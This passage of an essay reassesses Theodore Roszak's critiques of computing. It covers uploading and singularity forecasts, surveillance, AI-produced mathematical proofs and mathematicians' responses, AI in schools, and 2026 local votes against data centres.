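The simple charge of hypocrisy fails against Roszak because he never told anyone to give up computers or medicine. Sale is more open to the charge, since he thought the computer was fatally flawed no matter who used it.

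Glendinning's objection is harder for Roszak to answer. He is grateful because technology helped him, and a worker poisoned in an electronics plant would judge it differently. He half concedes this when he says he suspects that pollution from making such drugs gave him asthma, though he offers no evidence for it. Feeling conflicted also doesn't commit anyone to anything. Someone can agonise over each new device and still buy all of them, and Roszak does not say when a neo-Luddite should refuse.

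Something similar happened to his allies. Glendinning, looking back on the circle for the bicentenary of the Luddite risings, wrote that most of its members had got a computer and a cell phone. She added that more than one had insisted, for strategic reasons, that the group stop talking about technology at all.

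## How Roszak's claims have fared since 1994

In 2000 Roszak reissued *From Satori to Silicon Valley*, a lecture he had first given in April 1985, with two afterthoughts that are much gloomier than the hopes he had expressed for the internet in the second edition in 1994.

The lecture describes two wings of the 1960s counterculture. The reversionaries, as Roszak calls them, wanted to return to the village, the farm or the tribe. His example is Stephen Gaskin, who in 1971 led a caravan of buses from San Francisco to a 1,700-acre farm in Tennessee. The technophiles thought that industry, if developed far enough, would solve the problems it had caused. Their hero was the inventor Buckminster Fuller, whose geodesic domes were supposed to house free communities in deserts and swamps. Roszak points out that most of the domes leaked, and that the plywood and fibreglass had to come from a distant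 industrial city. By 1985 he already suspected an "insurmountable hostility" between large-scale technology and the values the counterculture wanted to save.

By 2000 Roszak thought both wings had lost. He wrote that the "corporados", who saw the computer only as something to sell, "have picked up all the marbles". He saw their world depicted in William Gibson's cyberpunk novels and in the film *Blade Runner*. Earlier anti-utopian writers had assumed that only a state could be strong enough to rule the world. The cyberpunks imagined companies ruling it instead, regimenting everyone without bothering to clean up the mess.

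Much of this looks right. Richardson and Kramer open their reassessment of Roszak with the heads of the largest technology companies lined up at the presidential inauguration of January 2025. But Roszak's claim that this third force had "no idealistic dimension at all" is harder to defend. Richardson and Kramer quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who believes that more technology can solve any material problem. He holds the technophile creed and has a great deal of money in technology, so perhaps some of the technophiles became the corporados.

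### Immortality and Big Brother

In the other afterthought, Roszak wonders why intelligent people become ecstatic about a new way to order a pizza. He suggests that they really want life beyond the body. Robert Jastrow of NASA had predicted that a scientist would one day transfer his mind into a computer and live forever. The physicist Frank Tipler expected far-future computers to resurrect the dead as simulations. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, reported that many hackers hoped to back themselves up on tape. Roszak traces the wish to Plato and Descartes, who set the calculating mind above the perishable body.

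He puts the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge in the same group. Vinge told *Wired* in 1995 that if people ever made machines as smart as humans, it would be a small leap to machines smarter than any human, and that this would end "the human race within the animal kingdom".

Roszak never says where this forecast goes wrong. He offers a motive for it, but a motive cannot show that a forecast is false, because people sometimes wish for things that then happen. At most, it is a reason to check the arguments more carefully. Someone could equally say that Roszak doubted thinking machines because he wanted people to be special, and that wouldn't prove that machines can think. To answer Vinge, Roszak needed to show that nobody will build a machine as smart as a person, or that such a machine would not lead to a smarter one. The motive also doesn't fit Vinge very well, since what Vinge told *Wired*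 sounds more like a warning than a promise of eternal life.

Roszak has a better point against Jastrow, who assumed that "mind is the essence of being" and that a person could therefore survive the loss of the body. A machine with all of a scientist's memories might be a second person, in which case the scientist would still die. But this objection applies only to uploading, since a machine could outthink everyone alive without being a continuation of any of them.

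In January 2004 Roszak returned to the politics of the computer in "Raging Against the Machine", a *Los Angeles Times* article about Apple's "1984" commercial. The commercial had introduced the Macintosh twenty years earlier by showing a young woman hurling a sledgehammer at a screen filled with the face of Big Brother. The article argued, according to its subheading, that Apple had suggested its computers would smash Big Brother but that technology had given him more control. In 1984 the commercial's art director, Brent Thomas, had more or less expressed Roszak's long-held view of the industry when he said that Apple never claimed the computer would set people free and that "this was strictly a marketing position".

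Later events supported Roszak on surveillance. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting the telephone records of millions of Americans and obtaining data from internet companies, including Apple.

### Proofs, theories and master ideas

Roszak argued in 1986 that minds work with ideas and computers only with data. If so, no computer could produce a great scientific theory, let alone a master idea such as human equality. In Publishers Weekly's summary of his view, ideas have living meanings and produce convictions, "something machines will never have".

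AI systems have now proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices, or square tables of numbers, takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations, and that no method can do it in substantially fewer (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, November 2026). The schoolbook method takes about n^3. Researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.37 over several decades, and many expected it to reach 2. The Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, was also proved with AI that month. In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture (GeekRadar, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, December 2026).

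The matrix result is hard to reconcile with Roszak's picture of the computer as a very fast clerk. A proof that no faster method exists has to cover every possible method, which no collection of stored examples could do. The result also contradicted what many experts believed, so the system was not just repeating accepted opinion.

Part of Roszak's claim still holds, because people posed the problem that the machine solved. On his account, it takes an idea to make a question worth asking. Mathematicians had little reason to ask about the exponent of matrix multiplication until 1969, when Volker Strassen found a method faster than the schoolbook one. While the machine answered an existing question, a new theory changes which questions people ask. Darwin's theory of natural selection gave biologists reasons to ask about rudimentary organs that had seemed mere curiosities.

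The mathematicians closest to Roszak on this are 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in their subject. They signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. According to *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026), the declaration appeared a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems, but object to AI companies using them as a benchmark. They regard solving problems as a tool and a proxy for understanding. In the past, someone who solved a famous problem had usually found a new insight or method, which other mathematicians then lectured on, argued about and simplified until they could teach it to students. The signatories fear that if companies produce true-or-false verdicts ever faster,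 they may destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

Sang-il Oum, a mathematician at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, welcomed the declaration in an interview for Jeong's article *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (2026). He said that more and more people who didn't understand the mathematics were writing papers on small counterexamples that a language model had found for them. His complaint resembles Roszak's worry about data glut.

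But the medallists do not go as far as Roszak. They allow that AI may produce ideas that are correct and new, though they say these ideas will not come alive unless mathematicians develop them and fit them into the rest of the subject.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that the medallists' objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups already ran to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician could fully absorb. It may take many mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces, which Nguyen does not necessarily see as a defect. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks one person must be able to understand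 a whole proof. But people would still have to do the interpreting, so Nguyen and the medallists seem to differ mostly over whether companies will leave people time for it.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a test that bears more directly on the question of theories. As The Free Press Journal (October 2026) reported in *'It's Soon'*, he would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. General relativity suits Roszak's purposes because Einstein started from the thought that a person in free fall feels no weight, rather than from an accumulation of measurements.

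Einstein had that thought in 1907, however, and in 1911 he published a calculation of how gravity bends light, so the system's training material would include the beginnings of the theory. Anyone who asked the system for a theory of gravity consistent with Einstein's earlier work would also have already posed the problem. In a stricter version of the test, the system would have to notice for itself that Newton's theory needed replacing. If it did, and found the replacement, Roszak's claim about scientific theories would be false. A failure would show much less, since a later system might succeed.

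A proof checker can confirm a theorem, but nobody has proposed a comparable check for a moral idea, such as that all men are created equal, and it is hard to see how anyone could. A language model can put a new moral principle into words. Roszak could answer that a master idea is one people come to believe and live by, so a sentence that convinces nobody does not qualify. This would protect his claim, but it would also turn a prediction about what machines can produce into a view about conviction, which no result in mathematics could confirm or refute.

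### Computers in schools

Roszak argued that children would learn to think less well with computers in schools. The *Kairos* review of *The Cult of Information* quotes the preface, where he feared that schools would dilute reason and imagination with "low grade mechanical counterfeits".

Kwon Hyun-woo, a doctoral student in applied mathematics at Brown University, described something like this happening now in an interview with Jeong. Kwon said that students ought to struggle with exercises until they find their own ideas, but when a language model gives them a single ready answer, they miss the chance to look at the problem in several ways.

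Researchers have not yet shown how common or how serious the problem is. In *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (November 2026), Education Week reported on a Stanford review of 1,686 papers. Only 52 of them, about 3 percent, could test cause and effect. In those studies, students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

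These results are awkward for the companies that sell AI to schools, but they don't show that Roszak was right, because a product that doesn't consistently help may still do no harm. They fit somewhat better with Thornburg's view that technology is neutral. They also don't settle Roszak's deeper worry about how children would come to see their own minds.

Some school districts have not waited for better evidence. In September 2026, the two largest in the United States announced restrictions on students' use of generative AI, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (September 2026). New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. New York's cutoff is close to the one Roszak suggested when he told Drake that hands-on computing could wait until high school or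 college. The decisions are evidence that officials share his worry, but not that the worry is correct. Still, if only 52 studies can support any conclusions about causes, caution with young children seems reasonable.

### Who sets the pace

In his 1997 foreword, Roszak called it arrogant to insist that inventors, and the corporations that control them, could "prescribe their own values and limits". *Theodore Roszak, "In Defense of the Living Earth"*, a set of college course notes on the foreword, restates this as the claim that society needs to control technology. Events cannot prove a claim about who ought to decide true or false, but they can show whether the public wants that control and how it uses it when given the chance.

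American voters had such a chance on 3 November 2026, when local ballots in ten states included 41 measures on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI depends on. Political Wire (November 2026) reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* that voters sided against the industry almost everywhere. Opponents complained of utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026).

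Of the four parts of Roszak's programme, the votes came closest to "democratize", and in most places voters also chose to scale down. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where the industry won its only vote. A town can keep a data centre off its own land, but the company may build it in the next county, and local voters can't decide how fast anyone develops AI. The complaints were mostly practical, which puts these voters, many of whom may use AI every day, nearer to Roszak's hungry weavers than to his biocentric neo-Luddites.

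The Luddite name has come back as well. Glendinning proposed reclaiming it in 1990, and in July 2026 Salon ran an article headlined *It's time to reclaim the Luddite*. Colin Marshall's essay for Open Culture, *Rage Against the Machines* (2026), mentions "Luddite clubs" on college campuses and a "Summer of Ludd" without social media at the New School in New York. This may owe nothing to Roszak, since the name has been in use for two centuries.

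Marshall attributes the revival to the AI boom, which has made even "knowledge workers" afraid for their livelihoods. In 1986 Roszak complained that comfortable suburban Americans, confident in the information economy, did not much care what happened to people in the older industries. Some people now interested in the Luddites hold jobs that the information economy was supposed to make safe.
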